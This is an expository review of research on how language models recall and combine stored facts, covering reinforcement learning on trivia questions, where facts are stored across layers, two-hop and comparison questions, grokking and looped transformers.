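If models can improve their recall by thinking, perhaps they can also learn to think in ways that help recall. To test whether reasoning models already do this as well as they can, Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first added "think step-by-step" to the prompt. The cue raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by about one point on two sets of factual questions, and three other models also improved slightly. On mathematics problems, three of the four models did slightly worse with the cue. Training on mathematics had apparently left a little room to improve how the models reasoned about facts.

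They then compared two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. One was supervised training on reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The model generated the traces itself, and the researchers kept 40,000 that led to a correct answer. These are loose step-by-step examples. They include the model's guesses, doubts and changes of mind, and they could contain factual errors because the researchers checked only the final answer.

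The other method was reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a question and makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring ones. The model made eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned 1 point if its answer matched the reference exactly, half a point if it contained the reference, and nothing otherwise, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The score did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

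The results include two measures. Exact match requires the model's answer to match the reference after minor normalisation. The recall measure is looser. It uses another language model to extract a single answer from the response, then checks whether that answer contains the reference. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Measure | Before training | After supervised traces | After reinforcement learning |
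|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 36.5 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | Looser recall | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | Exact match | 6.0 | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| Natural Questions | Looser recall | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (two or more facts) | Exact match | 7.5 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| HotpotQA (two or more facts) | Looser recall | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning raised exact match by 27.1 points, while supervised traces raised it by only 2.3. Most of this difference came from the form of the answers, not from memory. Before training, the looser measure was 23.6 points higher than exact match because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong form. After reinforcement learning, that gap was only 6.4 points, so about 17 of the 27 points came from stating answers in the expected form, which the reward explicitly encouraged. The supervised traces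 kept the model's original way of answering, so they could hardly have taught it a new one.

On the looser measure, reinforcement learning raised the score by 9.9 points and supervised traces raised it by 3.7. Reinforcement learning still had a clear advantage, but its gain was less than three times as large, compared with nearly twelve times on exact match. The gains carried over to other sets of questions but were much smaller. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, the looser score rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

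Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a summary of the same work, attributes the advantage to training on the model's own attempts as it changes, not just to seeing correct traces. This is plausible because reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average of its group of eight. If all eight earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, so training concentrates on facts it recalls only some of the time. The supervised traces contained no failures, and many probably came from questions the model could already answer reliably. But the two methods also differed in what they rewarded, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

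The traces do not show a better method of recall. After reinforcement learning, the average trace on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens. In one example, the original model reasoned its way to the wrong author of *Plain Tales from the Hills*, while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" almost immediately. In another, the trained model considered several countries before correctly placing a dam in Mexico. Ma and Hewitt say that the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Testing it with reasoning switched off would show whether its direct recall had improved, but the paper does not include that test.

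Ma and Hewitt also tried supervised training on conclusion-only examples, which give a question and an answer with no real reasoning between them. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 60.1 per cent to about 26 per cent. Part of the drop must come from losing the reasoning, but the original model still scored 45.2 per cent when the researchers prevented it from reasoning. The training therefore seems to have damaged direct recall as well, or at least the model's ability to show it in this format.

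### From single facts to combinations

These studies show that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it until it writes something first. They don't show that this is why models fail to combine newly taught facts. Most of their questions need only one fact, and the models had learned these facts in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues chose single facts deliberately, and about 90 per cent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the remaining, more complex questions, but there were too few for a precise comparison. The clearest exception to the single-fact pattern is HotpotQA, where reinforcement learning gained just 2.1 points on the looser measure.

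A simple recall explanation also doesn't fit the size of the failure. Suppose a model can directly recall about two-thirds of facts, roughly as the frontier models did with Wikipedia. If its successes are independent, it should recall both facts for a two-hop question 44 per cent of the time, which is a serious loss of accuracy but still far better than chance. In the birth-year experiment, the model could recall about 95 per cent of individual years when asked, yet its direct comparisons were close to chance.

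A defender of the recall explanation could answer that producing a fact on request is easier than recalling it unprompted. The results for rare facts support this, since they show that a stored fact may be available in one context but not in another. Newly taught facts, which a model has seen in only a few phrasings, could be an extreme case. But if every failure to use a fact counts as a failure of recall, no result could disprove the explanation. Testing it requires a way to check whether the network has recalled the facts internally, independently of whether its final answer is right.

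Researchers could also test recall on its own by teaching a model new facts, using reinforcement learning to make it recall each one reliably, and then asking for direct answers that combine them. The closest existing evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where recall practice helped one model compare birth months directly but did not help it compare majors. Better recall may therefore be enough only when the values are few and simple.

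## How a fact's training history limits its use

Recall practice starts from facts already in the weights, but the problem may arise earlier, when the model first learns a fact. Training may store the sentence about Piet Marrow's birth in a form that the model can repeat but not reason from. If so, later reasoning examples would not help the model use that fact, however good they were.

### One biography or five

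Allen-Zhu and Li tested how storage affects recall in *Knowledge Storage and Extraction*, a companion to their experiments on months and majors. They again trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. In the basic version, each person had one biography, whose six facts always came in the same order, starting with the birth date. The models memorised these texts, correctly predicting the first token of a fact more than 99 per cent of the time when given the biography up to that point.

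The researchers then fine-tuned a model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. Each question requires recalling only one fact, with no reasoning. The model correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates (33 per cent), which come right after the name in every biography. With full fine-tuning, the model correctly answered almost every question about the first half but still failed on the second. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times failed too.

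More varied biographies solved the problem.

| What the model read about each person | Right answers about new people (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One biography in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One biography with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6 |

To find out why, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal state. They fed a biography to the model and applied the probe just before each fact. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had tied "Meta Platforms" to the preceding details about Anya, such as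 her birth date and university, rather than to Anya herself. A question that contains only her name provides none of those details.

When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could recover all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared. Shuffling plausibly helps because the employer no longer always follows the same details, which leaves the name as the only reliable clue.

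### Practice during learning and practice afterwards

The practice questions worked far better when the model was trained on them while it was still learning the biographies. When the original training mixed one biography per person with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it first learned facts about the practice half from the questions, then gradually connected them with the biographies. It began to answer questions about the other half only after that.

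Other people's biographies can also help. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and used only the celebrities in the practice questions. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies hadn't changed. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. A model can therefore sometimes use a fact it has read in only one version, if it has learned from similar material to attach facts to names.

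Later practice can sometimes help. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses a much simpler network mathematically. In that network, fine-tuning on some facts can make others accessible if it covers enough of the sentence patterns that expressed them in pretraining. Roughly, the number of fine-tuning examples times the number of wordings per fact must be well above the number of patterns. Otherwise, the network can store facts in its weights but be unable to use them to answer questions.

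Practice on poorly stored facts may even do harm. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* reports that fine-tuning on questions about less well-stored facts makes a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. The paper suggests that this training encourages the model to use a general shortcut that produces something plausible instead of answering from memory. Reasoning examples about newly taught people might also encourage such shortcuts, though the study tested only factual questions.

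This kind of storage fault doesn't explain the failure on the comparison task. Hu and colleagues taught each birth year in ten phrasings, and their model could produce about 95 per cent of the years from the names. The experiment on months and majors also used five shuffled biographies per person, the best condition in the table. A storage fault could explain these failures only if it left facts easy to recall but hard to use in an inference.

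### The same fact in different layers

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied direct answers that combine a newly taught fact with a long-known one. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", without having seen any reasoning examples. They also found that a fact's training history can limit its use in such answers.

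The researchers divide the parts of the network that produce such an answer into three groups. Informative components hold the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components turn the question into a signal that triggers the fact, and downstream components turn the result, Tokyo, into the answer. To find the informative components, the researchers replaced the weights of one component C with its fine-tuned weights, left the rest of the network as it was before fine-tuning, and measured the gain:

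I(C) = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

R measures how well the network answers, for example by the log-probability of the right answer. A downstream component can keep its old weights, so its score measures how much R improves when it receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned network. An upstream component's score measures how much more the answer depends on it once later layers have their new weights.

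In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, the informative components for where John Doe lives were mainly in the early and middle layers, where the network processes his name. For facts used in the second step of reasoning, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", they were mainly in the late layers. To answer a question about the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple, the model must find Tokyo before it can use that fact.

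Feng and colleagues checked this by keeping some layers fixed while the model learned the new facts. The table gives the average rank of the right conclusion among the possible answers, where zero means it always came first.

| Layers that could not change | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

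In every row but the last, the model recalled the new facts perfectly, with an average rank of 0.00. Two models can therefore do equally well on a recall test while only one can use the fact in a given inference. This is the best evidence that how a fact is stored matters separately from whether the model can recall it.

But ordinary fine-tuning (first row) stored the facts well enough for both positions. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* similarly describes two routes by which fine-tuned facts reach the answer, one starting where the network processes the name and the other at the last token before the answer. In some cases, either route is enough. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to store a new fact in the wrong place, though the result may depend on the details of training. Feng and colleagues often found that the model drew conclusions only at certain learning rates, and they focused on the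 rates where it did so most reliably.

### Should the examples come before the facts?

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops the upstream and downstream components when it trains on a consequence of a fact already stored in its weights. It can lower its loss by memorising the consequence, or by learning to retrieve the fact and derive the consequence from it. The second solution also works for other facts. If the consequence comes before the fact in training, the fact is not yet in the weights, so the model can only memorise the consequence.

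To test this, the researchers gave each city an arbitrary animal and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". The "wug" sentences are conclusion-only examples. The researchers trained one model on all the facts before the conclusions, another on the conclusions first, and a third on both in mixed order. They then trained each model on "dax" facts about new people and tested it on the matching "wug" conclusions.

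All three models learned their training data, but the one trained on the conclusions first did much worse on the new people. Order also affected three other models, including Llama 3 8B. Training on the conclusions first still improved results on new people slightly, which the theory doesn't explain.

Conclusion-only examples rarely work this well for direct answers. They may have done so here partly because the model only had to replace a city with its animal. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could do something similar when it gave the luckiness score of a new person's major.

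The experiment doesn't test whether reasoning examples must always come before the facts they are supposed to help with, because the facts about the held-out people came last in every condition. Its result concerns the people in the examples, for whom the facts must come before the conclusions. For held-out people, the theory allows either order. Their facts should come after the examples if the examples change how the model stores later facts, but the order shouldn't matter if the examples teach the model to use facts as it normally stores them.

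Another experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the second possibility. They trained one copy of the model on "dax" facts and then on the conclusions, and recorded how the weights changed in the second stage. They added this change to another copy, which had learned different cities for the same people and had never seen a "wug" sentence:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

One copy of the model learned a set of facts and the conclusions that follow from them, while a second copy learned only a different set of facts. For conclusions from the second set, transferring a weight change from the first copy to the second improved the average rank from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, where the change came from a copy trained on the conclusions alone, the rank only improved to 8.38. The second copy had learned its facts without any training in reasoning, yet it could use them once it received the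 first copy's weight change. The change also carried over some of the original conclusions, so the first copy had partly memorised its examples.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on months, the model also learned the facts about everyone before it saw the conclusion-only examples. Once those examples covered enough people, its direct answers about people not in the examples were mostly right. In their experiment with one biography per person, by contrast, practice questions helped while the model was learning the facts but hardly at all afterwards. These results suggest that the timing of practice matters most when the model would otherwise store the facts badly.

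Training order doesn't explain why the models failed on the fictional couples. Balesni and colleagues tried mixing facts with worked examples, and they tried training in stages with the facts first. Both approaches worked for Feng and colleagues, but Balesni and colleagues' models stayed at or near chance when answering directly about new couples. The missing test is to train one model on the examples before it learns the facts about the held-out couples, and another on the same examples afterwards.

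### Facts that are easy to recall but hard to build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that long-known facts also differ in how well a model can build on them. They took 70 relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. If the label for Europe is "crab", for example, Paris and Munich are both labeled "crab". They fine-tuned models on the labels of some places without mentioning continents, then tested them on other places. These are again conclusion-only examples, because the training text links Paris to "crab" without explaining why.

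All 11 models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, learned the training labels perfectly. Their accuracy on new cases varied greatly between relations, and the best predictor of it was how accurately a probe could predict the original answer before fine-tuning. The probe reduced the network's state at the word "Paris" to 16 numbers and used a weighted sum of them to predict "Europe". Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on new cases ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

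Some relations may be easier only because they involve famous places or the model recalls them better. Mehri and Schütze therefore controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training cases and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. They call a fact "active" if a model can build on it in this way and "inert" if the model can only recall it.

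The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. If a model wrongly gave Munich the label for Asia, Asia was more likely to be among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the model's own answers to the ordinary question of which continent Munich is in. The fine-tuned model seems to have relied on the information the probe could detect, even where ordinary recall would have given the right continent.

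This supports the storage explanation more directly than the biographies do, because it separates storage from recall and, in part, from frequency. But the researchers counted how often Paris appears in pretraining text, not how often, or in how many ways, the text puts it in Europe. They also measured how readable the facts were without changing it, so another property of the relations could explain both readability and success. The task was also easier than combining two facts, since it only required relabelling one.

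### Two-hop questions about the real world

If storage is the problem, models should do better when they have long known both facts. Testing this is difficult because pretraining text may connect the start of a question directly with its answer. In 2024, researchers built a set of two-hop questions that excluded those whose start and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine the facts directly 80 per cent of the time when the entity linking them was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year.

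In both cases the model had learned the facts in pretraining, so a long training history isn't enough by itself. There are few countries, and they constantly appear in text alongside their capitals, languages and leaders. Years are much more loosely connected to the facts that involve them. The result doesn't show which of these differences matters.

The test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 per cent dates from January 2026 and mostly uses numbers to link facts. A question might ask for the motto of the 35th state to join the United States, or for the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. The linked facts have little to do with each other, so training text is unlikely to contain the combination. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5 per cent. The test also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may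 treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

Adding text with no information about the answer helped considerably. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt. Here are the percentages of direct answers that were correct.

| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with counting | Three facts | Three facts, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
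| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7 per cent with two facts and 3.9 per cent with three, and every model was at or near chance with four. The Gemini scores are slightly less certain because its developer doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. The test started the model's answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

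Counting didn't change the facts stored in the weights, so storage alone can't explain why it helped. Part of the limit seems to be how much computation the model can do before it answers. But in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B's gain from filler depended on the kind of filler, the prompt and the task, and some fillers worked partly by changing how the model behaved.

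A simple failure to recall the facts can't explain the low scores either. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer directly, it did worse than Opus 4, which got only 31 per cent of two-fact questions right.

Models did much better when they could recall two facts independently. When the prompt included filler or repeated the question, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, 89 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so about 86 per cent of the time. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, their scores fell to 36 and 7 per cent.

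The sums are more like the comparison task than two-hop questions are, because a model can recall both facts directly from the names in the question. Current models can recall two long-known numbers and combine them without writing out any reasoning. LLaMA2-13B-chat couldn't do this with newly taught birth years, but it is a far weaker model, so the difference could be due to the newness of the facts, the weakness of the model, or both.

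### Models from later in 2026

Direct answers have improved quickly since then. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved about half of the tasks that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of task that the best models could solve half the time had doubled about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks cover much more than combining facts, and some include questions that test only memory.

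OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The margin of error is wide because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale. The model improved markedly on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups.

Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 questions he wrote. In four of them, the model has to find an airport, identify the inventor it is named after, count the letters in his surname and answer with the chemical element that has that atomic number. These four questions differ in how much the model must work out to find the airport.

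| How the question identifies the airport | Astra (per cent right) | Sol (per cent right) |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| It serves the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

The effect of adding a hop varies a lot. Replacing "the Danube" with "the longest river through Ulm" lowered Astra's score by eight points, while replacing "Ulm" with "Einstein's birth city" lowered it by 42. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. He describes the comparison as unsystematic. Each model answered each question 20 or 50 times, but there were only 24 questions, and his count of the hops could be off by one.

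Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the text through the same layers more than once. This would give it another chance to look up a fact in an early layer after finding the bridge entity in a later one. Raschka still treats Astra's architecture as rumour. If Subramani is right, the improvement came from a change in how the network uses facts, not from better storage.

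### What else separates old facts from new ones

The results on long-known facts show that models can answer two-hop questions directly, but not that newly taught facts fail because of how the model stored them. A well-known fact may appear in pretraining text thousands of times, in many wordings and next to related facts. The text may also state the fact's consequences, which would give the model practice at using it.

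The amount of training could matter a great deal. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions with two to four hops directly. The models succeeded, but they needed exponentially more training data as the number of hops grew. A graded curriculum reduced the amount but did not remove the problem. Fine-tuning a model on facts about a few hundred invented people may be too small an experiment to teach this skill.

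Comparisons within a single model are more informative. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama could sometimes combine one new fact with one old fact, but not two new facts learned from separate documents. OLMo-7b could use a new fact in either position. So it's too strong to say that fine-tuning stores facts in an unusable form.

Whether the model already knows the bridge entity may matter more than how long it has known the facts. In these successes, the model had long known the bridge, such as Tokyo or the programming language Scala, whereas the bridge for the fictional couples was an invented spouse. In the "dax" experiment, the links from person to city and from city to animal were both new, but the city was familiar, and the model did well on new people. However, the training text never stated the link from city to animal on its own, so the experiment didn't quite teach two facts separately.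 A cleaner test would teach two new facts in separate documents, joined by a real city in one condition and by an invented person in the other. An unfamiliar bridge still can't explain the result on the comparison task, because that task has no bridge.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on majors is even harder to explain by how facts are stored. Their model had learned the facts in a way that let it retrieve a person's major from the name alone. It could then use the major to give most new people the right luckiness score, as Mehri and Schütze's results would suggest. But it did little better than guessing when it had to compare two people's majors and directly identify the luckier one.

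## Where in the network the second fact can be reached

A model can recall each of two facts separately but still be unable to chain them because of where they are stored in the network. Suppose the network works out in layer 20 that Ann Corvell's closest friend is Piet Marrow, but can look up Piet's birth year only in layers 5 to 12. By the time it has identified Piet, those layers have already run.

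On this account, the network has stored the fact about Piet correctly, and its lower layers easily retrieve 1994 if the question names him. Retrieval is difficult only when the network has to work out his name first.

### One question, layer by layer

*Hopping Too Late* traced this process in six pretrained Llama and Pythia models, using real-world questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To see what the network represented at each point, the researchers copied its internal state at one word and one layer into a second prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. If the model wrote about Lennon, the state represented him.

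LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers and is the base version of the chat model in the birth-year experiment. When it answered correctly, the stages typically came in this order:

1. Around layer 8, the state at the word "Imagine" first represents John Lennon.
2. Around layer 15, information about Lennon moves to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.
3. Around layer 17, the state at "is" first represents Yoko Ono.
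4. Around layer 33, her name becomes the top candidate for the next word.

These are averages, and the method found the bridge entity in only about half of the correctly answered questions and the final answer in 71 per cent. But the order is clear enough to show that the second look-up happens in layers well above those that did the first. If the network stored Lennon's marriage only in its lowest layers, it could not use that fact for the second look-up.

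If models make errors because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear at a later layer in the questions they get wrong. The researchers checked this on questions where the model could state both facts but not combine them. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in these questions, compared with 8.9 in the ones it got right. They describe this as the general pattern, but the difference was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the questions the model got wrong. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a late bridge entity causes the errors.

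### Sending a late result back down

In a more direct test, called back-patching, the researchers recorded the network's state at one word in a late layer, ran the same question again, and put the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same word. The rest of the network then ran as usual with its weights unchanged, so lower layers could process the late-layer state. Depending on the model and the word, this corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers. For LLaMA 2 13B, it corrected 32 per cent at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity and 36 per cent at the last word.

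Those figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A network with 40 layers has 780 such pairs, so the model got hundreds of attempts at each question, and the researchers knew the right answer when they picked the successful one. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical method and that chain of thought would be far more effective.

It is also unclear why a successful patch works. It may let the network reach a fact that only the early layers hold, or it may give the network more layers to finish a slow computation. Either way, the weights contained what the model needed to answer many of these questions, but a single ordinary pass didn't use it.

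The models in this study had learned the facts long before the test and had not trained on reasoning examples for it. Most of the evidence on what such examples change inside the network comes from small models trained from scratch.

### Training far past the point of memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts connecting 2,000 entities through 200 kinds of relation. They added two-hop examples in which the network was given an entity and two relations and had to predict the final entity without first stating the intermediate one.

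The researchers kept 5 per cent of the facts out of these examples. The network learned these "unpractised" facts individually but, unlike the "practised" ones, was never trained on two-hop questions that used them. This is a milder test than holding out entities, because each entity has 20 facts, and an entity with an unpractised fact still appears in examples through its other facts.

After 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised over 99 per cent of its training data but had never correctly answered more than 9.2 per cent of new questions about practised facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and its accuracy on these questions rose to almost 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

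How long it took depended on the number of two-hop examples per practised fact, which was 7.2 in that run. With 18 per fact, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities and facts made no difference if the ratio stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to store. Let A be the number of basic facts, P the number of practised ones and φ the number of examples per practised fact. Then the two solutions need to store about this many items:

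memorising the conclusions: A + φP

chaining the facts: at most 2A

In the run above, memorising requires storing 313,600 items, while chaining requires at most 80,000. As φ grows, memorising needs more storage, but the amount needed for chaining hardly changes. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. The researchers also found that stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts.

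But with unpractised facts, accuracy stayed at zero. The researchers extended the training to two million steps and saw no improvement.

### Why a fact needs two copies

The limit of 2A comes from the structure of the network. Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between runs and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers identify the bridge entity by layer 5 and the upper layers then look up the second fact. A fact used as a second step must therefore also be stored in the upper layers. Storing it there reduces the training loss only if some training example uses the fact as a second step.

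The network can therefore answer "When was Piet Marrow born?" correctly from its lower layers. But if no worked example has used his birth year as its second step, the upper layers have no copy of it, and the network cannot answer the question about Ann's closest friend. More examples about other people would not help, because each one creates upper-layer copies only of the facts it uses.

This is the most specific account so far of why conclusion-only examples might not carry over to new cases. The examples taught this network to chain facts, but it could only chain facts that were stored in the right place.

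### Chaining facts and comparing them

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when the network had to compare facts. They used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The worked examples again gave only the conclusion, such as that one person is younger than another. The network learned 10 per cent of the facts on their own, without any worked examples that used them. It again needed very long training, but it then compared these facts successfully too.

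A comparison question names both people, so the lower layers can look up both ages in parallel. The upper layers only have to compare the two values, and no fact needs a second copy. The unpractised facts are then in the same layers as the practised ones, and the network can use them in the same way. In a chained question, the second look-up can't start until the first has provided its subject.

The comparison task in the birth-year experiment is parallel in this sense, so layer order can't explain why LLaMA2-13B-chat failed at it. The task also has the same number of possible values, 20. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that an ordinary network could learn to make such comparisons directly from conclusion-only examples.

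Hu and colleagues may have used enough examples. If most of their 10,000 training instances were conclusions about the 420 people, there were more than 20 for every birth year. But their training stopped after at most 300 updates, while Wang and colleagues' network needed thousands just to fit its two-hop examples. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one model was pretrained and the other was trained from scratch. Still, the birth-year experiment was far too short to rule out a late improvement of this kind.

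The transfer and chain tasks are serial, because both go through a person the question doesn't name. Layer order could block a direct answer on these two tasks even if the model had learned to recall the relation. The model may therefore have failed the three tasks for different reasons, although its direct scores were all close to guessing.

In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues left some people's ages out of the training data. The network saw only a sample of comparisons between these people and others, and then had to compare two of the people whose ages were missing. It got 99.3 per cent right, and it had worked out most of the missing ages, although it was never trained to give them. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3 per cent (guessing would score 33.3). Both are old models, and the prompts contained thousands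 of facts. Even so, extensive training on the facts worked much better here than putting them in a prompt.

### Four kinds of two-hop question

Wang and colleagues tested chaining when both facts were practised and when neither was. Zhang and colleagues added the two cases where only one fact was practised. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of eight-layer network and data, with 7.2 conclusion-only examples per practised fact. Here are the percentages of right answers for this network and for a looped one, which runs the same layers twice.

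| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80 | 97 |
| Practised | Unpractised | Almost 0 | 97 |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost 0 | 84 |

In the ordinary network, success depended on whether the training examples had used the second fact as a second step. Suppose no example uses Ann's friendship with Piet, but one asks when Ida Crane's boss was born, and her boss is also Piet. The network has then been trained to use his birth year as a second step and can usually answer the question about Ann. If the examples use the friendship but never his birth year, it almost always fails.

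For the first of these cases to work, the state that represents Piet has to work the same way in the upper layers whether the network reached him through Ann or through Ida. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking the layer-5 state that represented the bridge entity in a two-hop question and replacing it with the state for the same entity from a different single fact. Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. Later, the answers stayed correct after the swap, first with states taken from practised facts and then with states from unpractised ones. Each improvement came at about the same time as the rise in accuracy on the matching kind of question. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the network was using the state.

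That explains the successes. To explain the failures, the researchers looked at what the upper layers do when the network answers a question about a single fact. They tried to predict the state in the last layer from the state in layer 5 with one matrix W:

h₈ ≈ W h₅

The fit was almost perfect for single facts, because the lower layers had already computed the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

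The researchers confirmed this by preventing layers 6 to 8 from reading the word that carried the entity. This hardly affected single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. Training on "Piet Marrow was born in 1994" thus teaches the upper layers to pass on "1994" but not to retrieve the year from Piet's name. The usual test of whether a model knows a fact can't detect this, because the model can pass it using the lower layers alone to retrieve the fact.

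### Two repairs

If the upper layers lack a usable copy of the unpractised facts, giving them one should help. Zhang and colleagues continued training layers 6 to 8 on those facts, but replaced the words with the internal states that represent the entity and the relation in two-hop questions. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the network wouldn't lose what it had learned. The extra training contained no two-hop examples using the unpractised facts. It took 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the network had failed.

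This may also explain why direct answers about the fictional couples stayed near chance in Balesni and colleagues' layered training. They trained lower layers on the marriages and higher layers on the birthplaces, which put the facts in the right order. But the higher layers learned where Hay was born from text that named Hay. When the model had to work out that Russ's spouse was Hay, the internal state it produced may have been too different from the one produced by reading Hay's name. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their upper layers on the same kind of state those layers would later receive. The problem is probably both the order of the layers and the form in which the bridge entity reaches the upper ones.

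In the second repair, the looped network, Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that every fact available in the first pass was available again in the second. This helped most with unpractised second facts, as the table shows. An appendix to their paper gives lower scores, about 80 per cent when only the first fact was unpractised and 60 per cent when both were, and doesn't explain the difference.

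Looping also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the entity's state in layer 5 with the layer 1 state produced when the text named the entity. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Because the same weights had to process both states, training pushed them towards a common form.

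The improvement depends on reusing layers, not just on depth. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared four layers run twice with eight separate layers, which take the same amount of computation. Only the looped network learned to chain unpractised facts. It took about 7,000 passes through the training data, or 2,000 if the layers ran four times for each question. The eight-layer network could identify the bridge entity even in questions it got wrong, but it failed at the second look-up.

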